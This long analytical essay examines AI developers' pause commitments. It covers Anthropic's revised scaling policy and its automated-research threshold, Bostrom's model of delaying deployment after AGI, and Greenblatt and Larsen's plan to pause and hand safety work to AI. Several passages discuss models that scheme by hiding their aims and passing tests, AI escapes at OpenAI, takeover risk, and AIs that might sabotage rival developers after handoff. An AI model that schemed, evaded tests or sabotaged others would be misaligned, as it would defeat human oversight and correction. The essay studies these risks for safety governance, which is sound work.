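OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards once it had confirmed that another developer had built or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It first had to judge that this would not meaningfully add to the risk, and it had to announce the change. Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, where it described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar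 ones. OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three on this point because it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival.

### What counts as automated AI research

The promises now rest on one threshold, and Anthropic has redefined it several times.

| Version | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | An early guess at level 4: a model whose weights would be a massive boost to a malicious AI programme |
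| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds: AI that fully automates entry-level AI research, and AI that dramatically accelerates effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, explicitly of progress in capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
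| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or an observed or expected doubling of progress that AI plausibly explains and that seems likely to accelerate further |

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test because gains in AI multiply from year to year. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Over two such years it grows 81-fold (9 × 9), and a developer has to make that gain in one year to meet the test. Making every researcher twice as productive probably wouldn't be enough, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

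In July, Anthropic settled another ambiguity about the threshold. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it. Progress continues at its old speed, although it would be half as fast without AI. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement and a steady trend gives little reason to expect that. This makes sense if the worry is speed, but it does less for people who worry about losing oversight of the research, since that could happen at any speed.

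On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress (filing quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models met the threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97; the threshold is 2.

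Reaching the threshold doesn't stop anything automatically. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. Whether it must delay depends on its lead over other developers, and the company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

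### Was the old promise worth keeping?

Karnofsky's main reason for dropping it was that a company pausing alone would do little good. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. An executive gave *Time* a similar reason, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting, but Karnofsky doubts that it would. He describes a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't show that they are dangerous. Anthropic has been in that zone with biological weapons since at least May 2025. Its models pass most of the quick tests, and a large laboratory trial did not settle the matter. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. He thinks a company that paused at this point would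 mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. He allows that a pause meant as a warning could one day be the best option, but he objects to promising one in advance.

He also argues that the promise made it harder to assess models honestly. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. The security those thresholds required could have meant pausing for years, so declaring that a model had crossed one would have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

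The November filing gives this argument some support. Nine months after removing the penalty, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold much like the one Karnofsky worried about. Securities law may explain part of that candour, since companies can get into serious trouble for misleading investors. The filing also shows the drawback of the change, because under the old policy, as Karnofsky read it, the same finding would have required a pause or slowdown. Anthropic could instead have relieved the pressure on its staff by keeping the penalty and letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed the threshold. It has moved towards outside review but still makes the decision itself.

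Williams and Freund accept much of Karnofsky's case in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They think being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that Anthropic won't follow in practice. Their larger worry is that other companies might use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They also note that the new roadmap and Risk Reports still largely rely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

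Mowshowitz objects to the broken promise itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says the abandoned commitments include one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. In a second post, he adds that many people had relied on Anthropic's promises when making important decisions, and he describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Karnofsky replies that the policy always contained language about revising it if rivals did not adopt similar rules, and that he had expected it to change. But he concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

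Karnofsky has a fair case about the policy's text, at least after version 2 widened the exception for rivals, but Mowshowitz is more convincing about trust. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew this promise partly because it expected to face that sacrifice soon. Karnofsky considered waiting to change the policy until the company had to invoke its exception, but he feared that rivals would then learn that such commitments last only until they become inconvenient. Rivals could have drawn the same lesson from the change in February.

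## Pausing between building AGI and deploying it: Bostrom's model

Anthropic promised to wait until certain safeguards were in place, but never worked out how long a wait would do more good than harm. Bostrom tried to calculate this in February 2026. He generally favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching AGI quickly and then delaying full deployment for some months or a few years while researchers make it safer.

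Bostrom's model weighs the risk that superintelligence will kill everyone if launched early against the deaths, during a delay, from diseases and old age that it might have cured.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom takes what philosophers call a person-affecting standpoint, counting only the interests of people alive now. Extinction is then terrible because it kills about eight billion people, but the loss of all later generations adds nothing to the harm. He doesn't claim that this standpoint is the right one. He left the impersonal standpoint, which includes later generations, for a later paper that he admits he may never write. In 2003 he argued from the impersonal standpoint that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

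If only living people count, the present is already dangerous, since about 170,000 of them die every day. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation, who can wait for a better surgeon but might die first. He rejects the common comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He estimates that without it, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of about that age in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.07 percent a year, and anyone who kept that rate for life could expect to live about 1,400 more years.

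If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The limit is this high because the potential gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent. When a reader objected to the 97 percent figure, Bostrom replied that he hadn't meant to call such a risk acceptable, only to show that launching superintelligence would raise average life expectancy at any risk below that. At a 97 percent risk, a person would have a 3 percent chance of an enormously long life and would otherwise die at once, and few people would take that bet.

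### When waiting stops being worth it

A developer can also launch later, after safety work has reduced the risk. In the basic version of the model, the risk falls by the same fraction every year. The calculation needs four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40 or 2.5 percent.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07 percent.
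- p is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- d is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces p. If p falls 10 percent a year, d is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

Now suppose the developer waits a little longer. People die at the rate m₀, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − p at a life lasting 1/m₁ years. Waiting therefore costs m₀(1 − p)/m₁ years of life per person per year. The benefit is that the risk falls at the rate d × p, and each bit of risk removed saves the same long lives, so safety work gains dp/m₁. People also live through the waiting time itself, which adds 1. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the cost equals the gains:

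m₀(1 − p)/m₁ = dp/m₁ + 1

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + d)

In his first appendix, Bostrom reaches the same answer by another route. He writes expected years of life as a function of the launch date and finds the date that makes it largest. If the starting risk is p₀, that date is (1/d) × ln[p₀(m₀ + d)/(m₀ − m₁)], which is exactly the time p₀ needs to fall to the launch level. (He writes r for the rate called d here.)

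Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year. The launch level is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 18.6 percent, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. By the same formulas, the wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. But about a fifth of the people alive at the start die during the wait, and the launch then has nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone else.

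The launch level doesn't depend on the starting risk. A developer who starts at 80 percent waits longer, 13.8 years, and then launches at the same 18.6 percent. The speed of safety work changes both the wait and the launch level. If a 20 percent risk falls 90 percent a year, d is about 2.3 and the developer launches after only 1.3 years, at a risk of 1 percent. The launch level is so low because each extra month of waiting removes so much risk.

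Bostrom's results for a range of cases show the pattern, with the launch level added from the formula:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
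| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait can therefore mean that safety work is going very well or that it is barely working. In the top row, the developer launches at once with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, because waiting another year would lower that risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of people would die during the year. With no safety progress, d is zero and the launch level goes back to 97 percent.

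Bostrom then makes the basic model more realistic. He first discounts future years by 3 percent a year, so that distant centuries of life count for less, and the 9.4-year wait grows to 11.3 years. When he also assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. Finally, he allows for people's reluctance to gamble with the life they already have, and the wait becomes 8.4 years. These changes are modest, but when a 50 percent risk falls by only 1 percent a year, discounting alone changes the answer from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

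### A burst of safety work after AGI

In the analysis so far, risk falls at a steady rate whether or not AGI exists. Bostrom thinks AGI's existence should make a large difference to that rate. Before AGI, safety researchers work with weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over to AGI. Once it exists, they can study the real system in a confined setting, look for the ways it fails, change it, and use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress at that point, which slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

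In his later model, he therefore separates the time before AGI from the pause after it and divides the pause into stages. He combines these stages with the three refinements above and works out eight scenarios. The table below shows progress at each stage in scenario 1, where AGI already exists. The last column comes from applying the basic formula to each stage in turn.

| Stage of the pause | Yearly fall in risk | Launch if risk is below |
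|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 2% |
| Next year | 25% | 8% |
| Next five years | 5% | 32% |
| After that | 2% | 54% |

The best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent. These are the points where one stage ends and the next begins.

The table shows why. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. It falls to 35 percent in the first 3.6 months and to 26 percent by the end of the next year, both still far too high to launch. Progress then slows to 5 percent a year, which makes waiting much less worthwhile. The launch level jumps from 8 to 32 percent, and the developer launches. If the risk starts at 20 percent, it falls to 14 and then 10 percent, and the developer launches on the same day. If it starts at 80 percent, it is still 42 percent after 1.3 years, so the developer keeps waiting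 through the slow five years and launches at 32 percent.

Two developers who both pause for 1.3 years may launch at different levels of risk, one at 10 percent and the other at 26 percent. The exact pause lengths depend on where Bostrom placed the boundaries between phases of safety research. Real research would slow gradually, which would spread the pause lengths out. His general advice, to wait while safety work is unusually fast and launch once it slows, doesn't depend on sharp boundaries.

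The burst also affects what a developer should do before AGI. In scenario 3, AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year until then. If the starting risk is 50 percent and the developer could have AGI immediately, the best plan is to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch with a risk of 26 percent. Waiting the five years first would reduce the risk at launch to about 20 percent, but in this model the extra safety isn't worth five more years of ordinary deaths. With a starting risk of 80 percent, hurrying is no longer the best plan. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the arrival of AGI very much, and he expects small changes in the length of the pause to matter more.

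### From a date to a rule

Bostrom's last main model lets the developer adjust the length of a pause based on what researchers learn during it, rather than fixing the length in advance. The developer doesn't know how dangerous the first AGI is, and its initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk.

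In scenario 1, the first test comes after about ten weeks. By then, the risk averaged over the seven possibilities has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. If the system passes, the more dangerous possibilities become less likely, and the average risk drops to about 24 percent. If it fails, the average rises to about 64 percent. The developer then decides again whether to launch or continue the pause, knowing that more tests are coming. No single launch date could be right after both results, so the best plan is a rule for what to do after each possible series of results.

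Bostrom finds that under the best such rule in scenario 1, the developer waits an average of 1.4 years before deploying a system whose initial risk was 1 percent, 4.9 years for one at 50 percent, and 8.9 years for one at 99 percent. The developer delays even the nearly harmless system because it doesn't know that the risk is so low.

Tests improve only slightly on a fixed launch date. In scenario 1, they lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In scenario 2, where the only difference is that safety improves twice as fast during the slow five years, tests shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Bostrom assumed that the tests are infrequent and can usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

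The model's assumption that more dangerous systems fail tests more often is too optimistic. Criticizing Amodei in *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may well understand its situation and hide its aims. Such a system could pass every test, and each pass would wrongly increase the developer's confidence that it was safe.

Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic suggests this is hard.

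### The generations left out

Readers on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, mostly attacked its standpoint. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would then probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the standpoint all things considered. He thinks ethics may be complicated enough that philosophers should work out one part at a time, and that concern for living people is one of those parts. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

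Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. A government can neglect future generations and still think it would be a catastrophe if there were none.

Even a little of that concern changes the results a lot. Another reader reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 percent risk falling 10 percent a year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy dropped from 1,120 years to 1,008, which is still very long, and by the formula the risk at launch dropped from 18.6 to about 6 percent. Every wait in Bostrom's basic results grew by at least four years. (The same reader found a misprint there. For a 95 percent risk falling 1 percent a year, the wait should be 31.4 years rather than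 14.3.)

The results are this sensitive because life expectancy hardly changes near the best launch date. Waiting several years too long only slightly reduces living people's life expectancy, which is measured in centuries, but makes extinction much less likely. Anyone who gives future generations some weight should probably wait well past Bostrom's dates.

Someone who cared only about humanity's survival could use the same arithmetic, but replace deaths from old age with the chance that something else, such as a war or a pandemic, wiped out humanity during the wait. If that chance were, for illustration, 0.1 percent a year, a 50 percent risk from AGI that fell by a tenth each year would justify waiting about 38 years, until the risk was below 1 percent. Binder (2021) had studied a similar trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational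 for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder also noted, with some worry, that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

### Nobody asked the patient

Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent when he compares launching superintelligence to a heart operation. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but launching superintelligence would affect everyone. Häggström thinks a developer should first have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban.

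Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued on LessWrong that a calculation of years of life leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he had discussed people's concern for their families. Older people may prefer a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but younger people may prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he guesses that the two roughly cancel out. He left the wish for the world not to end to the other paper, which he may never write.

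Bostrom answered the objection about consent by saying that analysing a choice doesn't settle who should make it. A patient can use a doctor's estimate of the odds and still refuse the operation. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means a developer can't treat a launch date from the model as permission to launch, especially when launching on that date has a 26 percent chance of killing everyone.

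Some readers will do roughly that, and Bostrom agreed with Kulveit that this was plausible. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) headed his summary of the paper in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it," though he did mention that it might make sense to slow down at the very end. Häggström thinks Bostrom has given himself an easy way out, since he can always say that the conclusions follow from the standpoint and aren't his own views.

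### Is safety work fastest just after AGI?

The short pause depends on the burst of progress. If progress in the first 1.3 years of scenario 1 were 5 percent a year, as in the next five years, the basic formula would give no pause for a starting risk of 20 percent and a pause of 6.3 years for 50 percent. With the burst, it gives a pause of 1.3 years in both cases.

Bostrom gives plausible reasons for the burst of safety progress but no measurements, and he chose the rates as illustrations. Amodei's view that safety researchers learn more from stronger models fits this idea, and so does how much OpenAI learned about its containment in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Neither shows that researchers could remove 30 percent of the risk from AGI in under four months, as they do in scenario 1. Capability may also rise so gradually that researchers could learn most of what they could learn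 from AGI by studying the systems just before it.

A more serious gap is that the model treats the AGI as harmless until launch. Researchers can probe it, change it and use its help for years with no risk that it escapes or someone steals it. But using AGI for safety research is a form of internal deployment, so the burst of safety progress comes from an activity that carries some of the danger the pause is supposed to avoid.

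Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is possible, for example because near-AGI systems help people make biological weapons. When he doubles the yearly death rate during the pause from 2.5 to 5 percent, the best pause in scenario 1 falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the starting risk is 20 percent, and from 6.3 to 2.6 years if it is 80 percent. A 2.5 percent yearly chance that the confined system killed everyone would shorten the pause similarly. A developer who wanted to use the whole burst would need very good security before AGI existed.

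The developer in the model also has no rivals. A real frontrunner's lead of a few months might be long enough for the 3.6-month pause, but a pause of 1.3 years or more would require rivals to stop too.

### How long people would live

Bostrom said on LessWrong that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, but it has very little effect on the result. If people could live for a million years, the wait in the basic model would shrink only from 9.4 years to 9.1. The wait depends much more on whether superintelligence greatly extends lives at all. If it added only 20 years to the present 40, the same developer should wait about 19.5 years and launch at a risk of around 6 percent.

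The model averages the extra years of life across people, so it gives the same answer whether everyone lives longer or a small elite lives much longer. One reader objected that rich people or powerful countries might keep the treatments for themselves. Others pointed out that the model includes no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If such outcomes are likely and safety work can prevent them, the case for waiting is stronger than in Bostrom's tables.

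The 40 years of life remaining without superintelligence is also an average. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year, the basic formula gives a best wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch, and that giving their interests extra weight would shorten the best wait for the population as a whole.

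Better medicine, by contrast, would lengthen the best pause. Suppose anti-ageing treatments brought death rates down to the 1,400-year level as soon as AGI existed, before anyone deployed it. In scenario 1, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a starting risk of 50 percent, and from 6.3 to 18 years for 80 percent. With a lower discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, these pauses would grow to about 15 and 34 years.

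One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are without superintelligence, even though they would greatly change his results. Bostrom did not give a number, but replied that progress on ageing had been slow and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world, though AI short of superintelligence might speed up the work. He took that as one more reason to pause as late as possible, when AI could already help with the medicine. The possibility of such treatments also makes a long pause less harmful, because fewer people would die during it.

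## Pausing once AI could take over safety research: the plan of Greenblatt and Larsen

Bostrom's developer has no rivals, so it can pause for as long as pausing is worthwhile by his calculation. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts instead from how much time a developer could realistically get. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sets out five plans, A to E, which depend on how much governments and companies are willing to sacrifice for safety. In 2026 he and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project wrote a detailed roadmap for Plan C, in which the leading company is willing to slow down but nobody makes its rivals do the same. They propose that the company keep developing its models until they are capable enough to take over safety research, and then pause for most of its lead.

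### How much time each plan buys

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading company | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside the company | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize control from people, at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. He still concludes that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. This conclusion depends on how likely each plan is as well as how safe it is. The AI 2040 team, which includes Greenblatt and Larsen, gives Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and thinks Plan D is the most likely, at 25 to 50 percent, according to a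 column by the Japanese company Timewell (2026).

The two to nine months under Plan C are Greenblatt's range for the company's lead. Plan B allows one to three years because a government can also hold back domestic rivals and hinder foreign ones.

The length of delay available to a developer also affects when it should use it. In a note to Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt imagines a developer with a fixed amount of delay, which it could use now, while its models are weak, or save for stronger ones. If it has only a little, he would spend most of it at the highest level of capability that the developer can make somewhat safe. With about ten years, he would slow progress throughout, spend part of the time just before handoff and leave some for the AIs afterwards. With decades, he would slow everything down, or perhaps stop immediately and look for ways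 to reduce the risk that don't rely on AI, such as enhancing human intelligence.

Plans B and C are both near the short end of this range, so the same reasoning favors a late pause in both. A government with three years could presumably slow down somewhat before then as well. Greenblatt also expects extra time to be easier to get once AI is more capable, though he admits it could become harder. If it does, a company that saves its delay for later may have less time than it expected.

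### From preparation to handoff

Greenblatt and Larsen published their roadmap, which they call a very rough draft, as a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until that year. They assume that a responsible company leads its nearest rival by 1 to 12 months. They also assume that the company's leaders will slow down for several months to reduce the risk of AI takeover, but lean towards continuing and will accept a large risk if it improves their chance of winning. The plan could also suit a US government that wanted to regulate its companies as strictly as it could without losing to China.

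The roadmap has four phases. During the preparation phase, models are too weak to threaten humanity by themselves or to transform safety research. This phase lasts until AI triples the speed of labour in AI research, or until it can do nearly everything that a fairly senior research engineer at an AI company did in early 2025. If every researcher worked three times as fast, overall progress would speed up by less than a factor of three. So if AI caused most of the near-doubling of progress that METR calculated for Anthropic, labour there must have more than doubled in speed, and the preparation phase may already be over.

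The company then keeps building more capable models while it uses its existing ones for safety work. By this time AI is useful enough to speed up important safety research, but there is also a serious danger of scheming, in which a model hides its own aims and behaves well so that people will trust it. The company also uses its models to gain time, for example by showing governments what the models can do, or by designing ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement.

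The pause begins when models reach a level that Greenblatt and Larsen call Min-H, short for minimum handoff. A model at this level has enough general ability to take over safety work if it is also aligned. It may still need training in particular skills, but not more general ability. It can at least automate AI research and ongoing safety work. The definition doesn't require the model to be trustworthy, so a scheming model could also trigger the pause.

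During the pause, the company stops increasing its models' general capability. It tries to make its existing models trustworthy and better at the kinds of safety work they don't yet do well enough.

It would be hard to tell when this trigger had been reached. Larsen guesses, with 80 percent confidence, that by then AI will be speeding up AI research labour by 5 to 100 times. The range is wide because safety research includes conceptual questions whose answers are hard to check, and models may become good at these long after they become excellent programmers. Toner and colleagues knew of no tests for similar skills, so a company that relied on its coding tests could easily pause too early or too late.

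After handoff, the AIs develop their successors, make the strategic decisions, and deal with outside dangers, such as a careless rival. Greenblatt wants people to keep control of longer-term questions, such as how to govern the Earth. The AIs should therefore stay corrigible, meaning that they follow the instructions of some designated group of people, are honest with it, and don't resist its corrections.

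The AIs then have to stop anyone else from building a misaligned superintelligence. They might develop alignment methods requiring so few resources that rivals adopt them too, or they might advance faster than every rival. Otherwise they would need a government to restrict their rivals, or would have to sabotage those rivals.

### The case for waiting until then

A company that pauses later has better AI to help with its safety research, so it gets more done in each month of the pause. It can also study models that are closer to the dangerous ones. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress after AGI for much the same reasons.

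Greenblatt and Larsen expect AI to speed up safety research less than AI research as a whole, because its questions are less clear and its answers harder to check. In one rough estimate, they assume that if AI speeds up the labour in AI research by a factor of s, it speeds up safety research by a factor of s^0.6. A threefold speed-up in AI research would then mean a 1.9-fold speed-up in safety research. They expect a fifteenfold speed-up in AI research at about the time AI can replace the best programmers, and that would speed up safety research by a factor of 5.1.

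On those figures, a three-month pause would produce about six months' worth of safety work if it began at the end of the preparation phase, and about 15 months' worth if it began at the fifteenfold speed-up. Across Larsen's range for Min-H, the pause would produce between eight months' and four years' worth. The four-year figure is probably too high, since the roadmap's forecast is that safety will lag further behind as AI becomes more capable.

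Greenblatt gives several reasons to stop at Min-H, although the argument for going that far seems to favour going further, since a smarter model would be a better assistant. More capable models are more likely to scheme, harder to oversee, and more dangerous if stolen. He also thinks the extra speed would help little, because people would still need months to understand and check the work before handoff, whether AI works 20 or 500 times as fast as they do.

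The argument also requires the risk before Min-H to be fairly low compared with the risk afterwards, a premise Greenblatt and Larsen never quite state. They concede that a company that continued to Min-H would probably run a substantial risk of takeover on the way there. But they think accepting some early risk is still better overall, because it leaves more time to prepare for handoff.

Whether a late pause is safer depends on the risk of catastrophe before Min-H, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company that saves its pause for Min-H faces a 10 percent risk on the way there and a 30 percent risk at handoff, for a total of 37 percent. If it pauses early instead, the risk on the way falls to 5 percent, but the company is less well prepared and faces a 40 percent risk at handoff. The total is then 43 percent, so the late pause is safer. But if the late pause means a 25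 percent risk on the way, its total rises to about 48 percent, and the early pause is safer.

Nobody has good estimates of any of these figures. The escapes at OpenAI in July and September 2026 caused no catastrophe, but OpenAI was trying to prevent them, and the models involved may have been well short of Min-H. This is some reason to doubt that reaching Min-H will be as safe as the plan requires.

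### Reasons to stop sooner or go further

Greenblatt and Larsen treat Min-H as the default level at which to pause. They would consider stopping sooner if the company expected to lose control of its models before reaching that level. A company with an unusually large lead could also pause along the way and still have enough time left at Min-H, though they think this is unlikely under Plan C.

Poor security is another reason to slow down early. If China's progress depends mainly on leaked American models and methods, an American slowdown loses almost none of the lead. American companies could then agree to advance only as fast as China would by itself. They might never stop completely, or they might keep to China's pace until Min-H and use up their lead there. This needs a good deal of coordination between the companies, so it suits a government's plan better than a single company's. With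 better security, an early slowdown loses more of the lead, because China no longer slows down with the leader.

Other circumstances favour going past Min-H without handing anything over. For instance, the company might be confident that somewhat smarter models wouldn't scheme, but still have a lot of preparation to do. It might also find that its safety research was limited by the capability of its AI rather than by how quickly people could understand the results. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the limit, in which case smarter models would mostly produce work that nobody had time to check.

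A company might also aim for something other than handoff, such as whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on computers. The copies could work at the speed of AI and would have human judgement, so people wouldn't need to trust an AI with the hardest questions. The roadmap gives a very uncertain estimate of three to five years for this, even with powerful AI and an enormous, well-funded effort. That makes it very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C. A company that tried could keep scaling up to what Greenblatt and Larsen call Max-C, the most capable AI that people can still control at a reasonable cost. They expect this level to be above Min-H but aren't sure. If it were lower, the company would lose control of its models before they were capable enough for handoff.

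The last exception is for people who can't stop the company from training one model after another. A safety team may be in this position under Plan D, and it might then do better to save its effort for a more capable model that could help it finish the basic preparations.

### How much of the lead to keep

Suppose the company reaches Min-H with a six-month lead. If it pauses for all six months, its rival will have caught up by the handoff. The company's AIs will then have to align a series of more capable successors while competing with a less careful developer that puts all its effort into capability. Doing this work thoroughly would make them fall behind, so they could keep up only by taking risks.

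The lead needed depends on how much extra work it takes to keep each new generation safe, which Greenblatt calls a tax. If the tax is negligible, the AIs can advance about as fast as a reckless rival. But it could also be far more than 100 percent. If the AIs had to spend ten times as much effort on safety as on capability, even a long lead would soon be gone.

In his essay for Redwood Research, he tentatively gives AIs that start out in good shape a better than 90 percent chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. At 30 times human speed, which he considers plausible, they could do as much thinking in one month as a person could in two and a half years, and a great many copies could work at once. They could also gain more time by persuading governments to act or by slowing down rivals.

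People don't speed up in the same way, so the company needs most of its lead in the months before handoff. In the example, it might pause for five months and leave one month for the AIs. It should pause for longer if it finds signs of scheming or the preparations go slowly, and hand over sooner if the rival is moving faster than expected.

Greenblatt admits that nobody will know how much time the AIs need, so the company will have to guess. If it pauses for too long, the AIs at Min-H might no longer have time to deal with the rival. That would push the company to train a more capable model, and training it would use up still more of the lead.

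### Letting rivals pass

Greenblatt and Larsen also consider what they call "self immolation," in which a responsible company permanently stops increasing capability and lets its rivals overtake it. In Carlsmith's terms, this is dropping out of the race. The company could then put all its resources into safety research and preparation for handoff, and give the results to whichever developer ends up handing over to AI. Giving up so much would also show governments and competitors that the company was serious.

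Greenblatt and Larsen see two problems. The companies that overtake the leading developer might be unlikely to apply its methods successfully, and a company's chief executive will almost certainly insist on staying ahead. They warn that the first problem could be a self-serving excuse, because a company that wanted to continue would like to believe it.

Greenblatt and Larsen think it quite plausible that people will look back on stopping as the obviously right choice. They compare it with refusing to take part in an atrocity that others would have carried out anyway. If they are right, the rest of their roadmap for staying in front is advice for a company that has already chosen the worse course, and they don't really resolve this. The practical case for the roadmap is that few companies will choose to be overtaken, and one that won't still needs to know how to use its lead.

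### Whether to trust the AIs with it

Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect their plan to be safe. They write that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, because a lead of a few months doesn't allow a high degree of safety. They recommend it only as a good use of limited time, and predict that companies will do something much less reasonable. Greenblatt's figure of more than 90 percent is compatible with this, since it applies only after a handoff to AIs that are already in good shape, and most of the danger comes before that point.

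The obvious objection is that the company may hand over safety research to a schemer. A model could do months of honest safety work and turn against the company only when asked to build its own successor. No earlier task would have been quite like that one, so a good record is weak evidence that the model can be trusted with it. Häggström worries that a misaligned system would pass every test in Bostrom's model. That worry is more serious here, because the company is about to give up the ability to correct its mistake.

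Greenblatt agrees that avoiding scheming is a large part of the problem, and this is one of his main reasons for handing over to the weakest models that can do the job. He also thinks the models don't have to be perfect, as long as they are aligned and wise enough to make the next generation more aligned and wiser, and so on. He is fairly confident that this kind of improvement can happen but much less sure how easy it is to get models good enough to start it.

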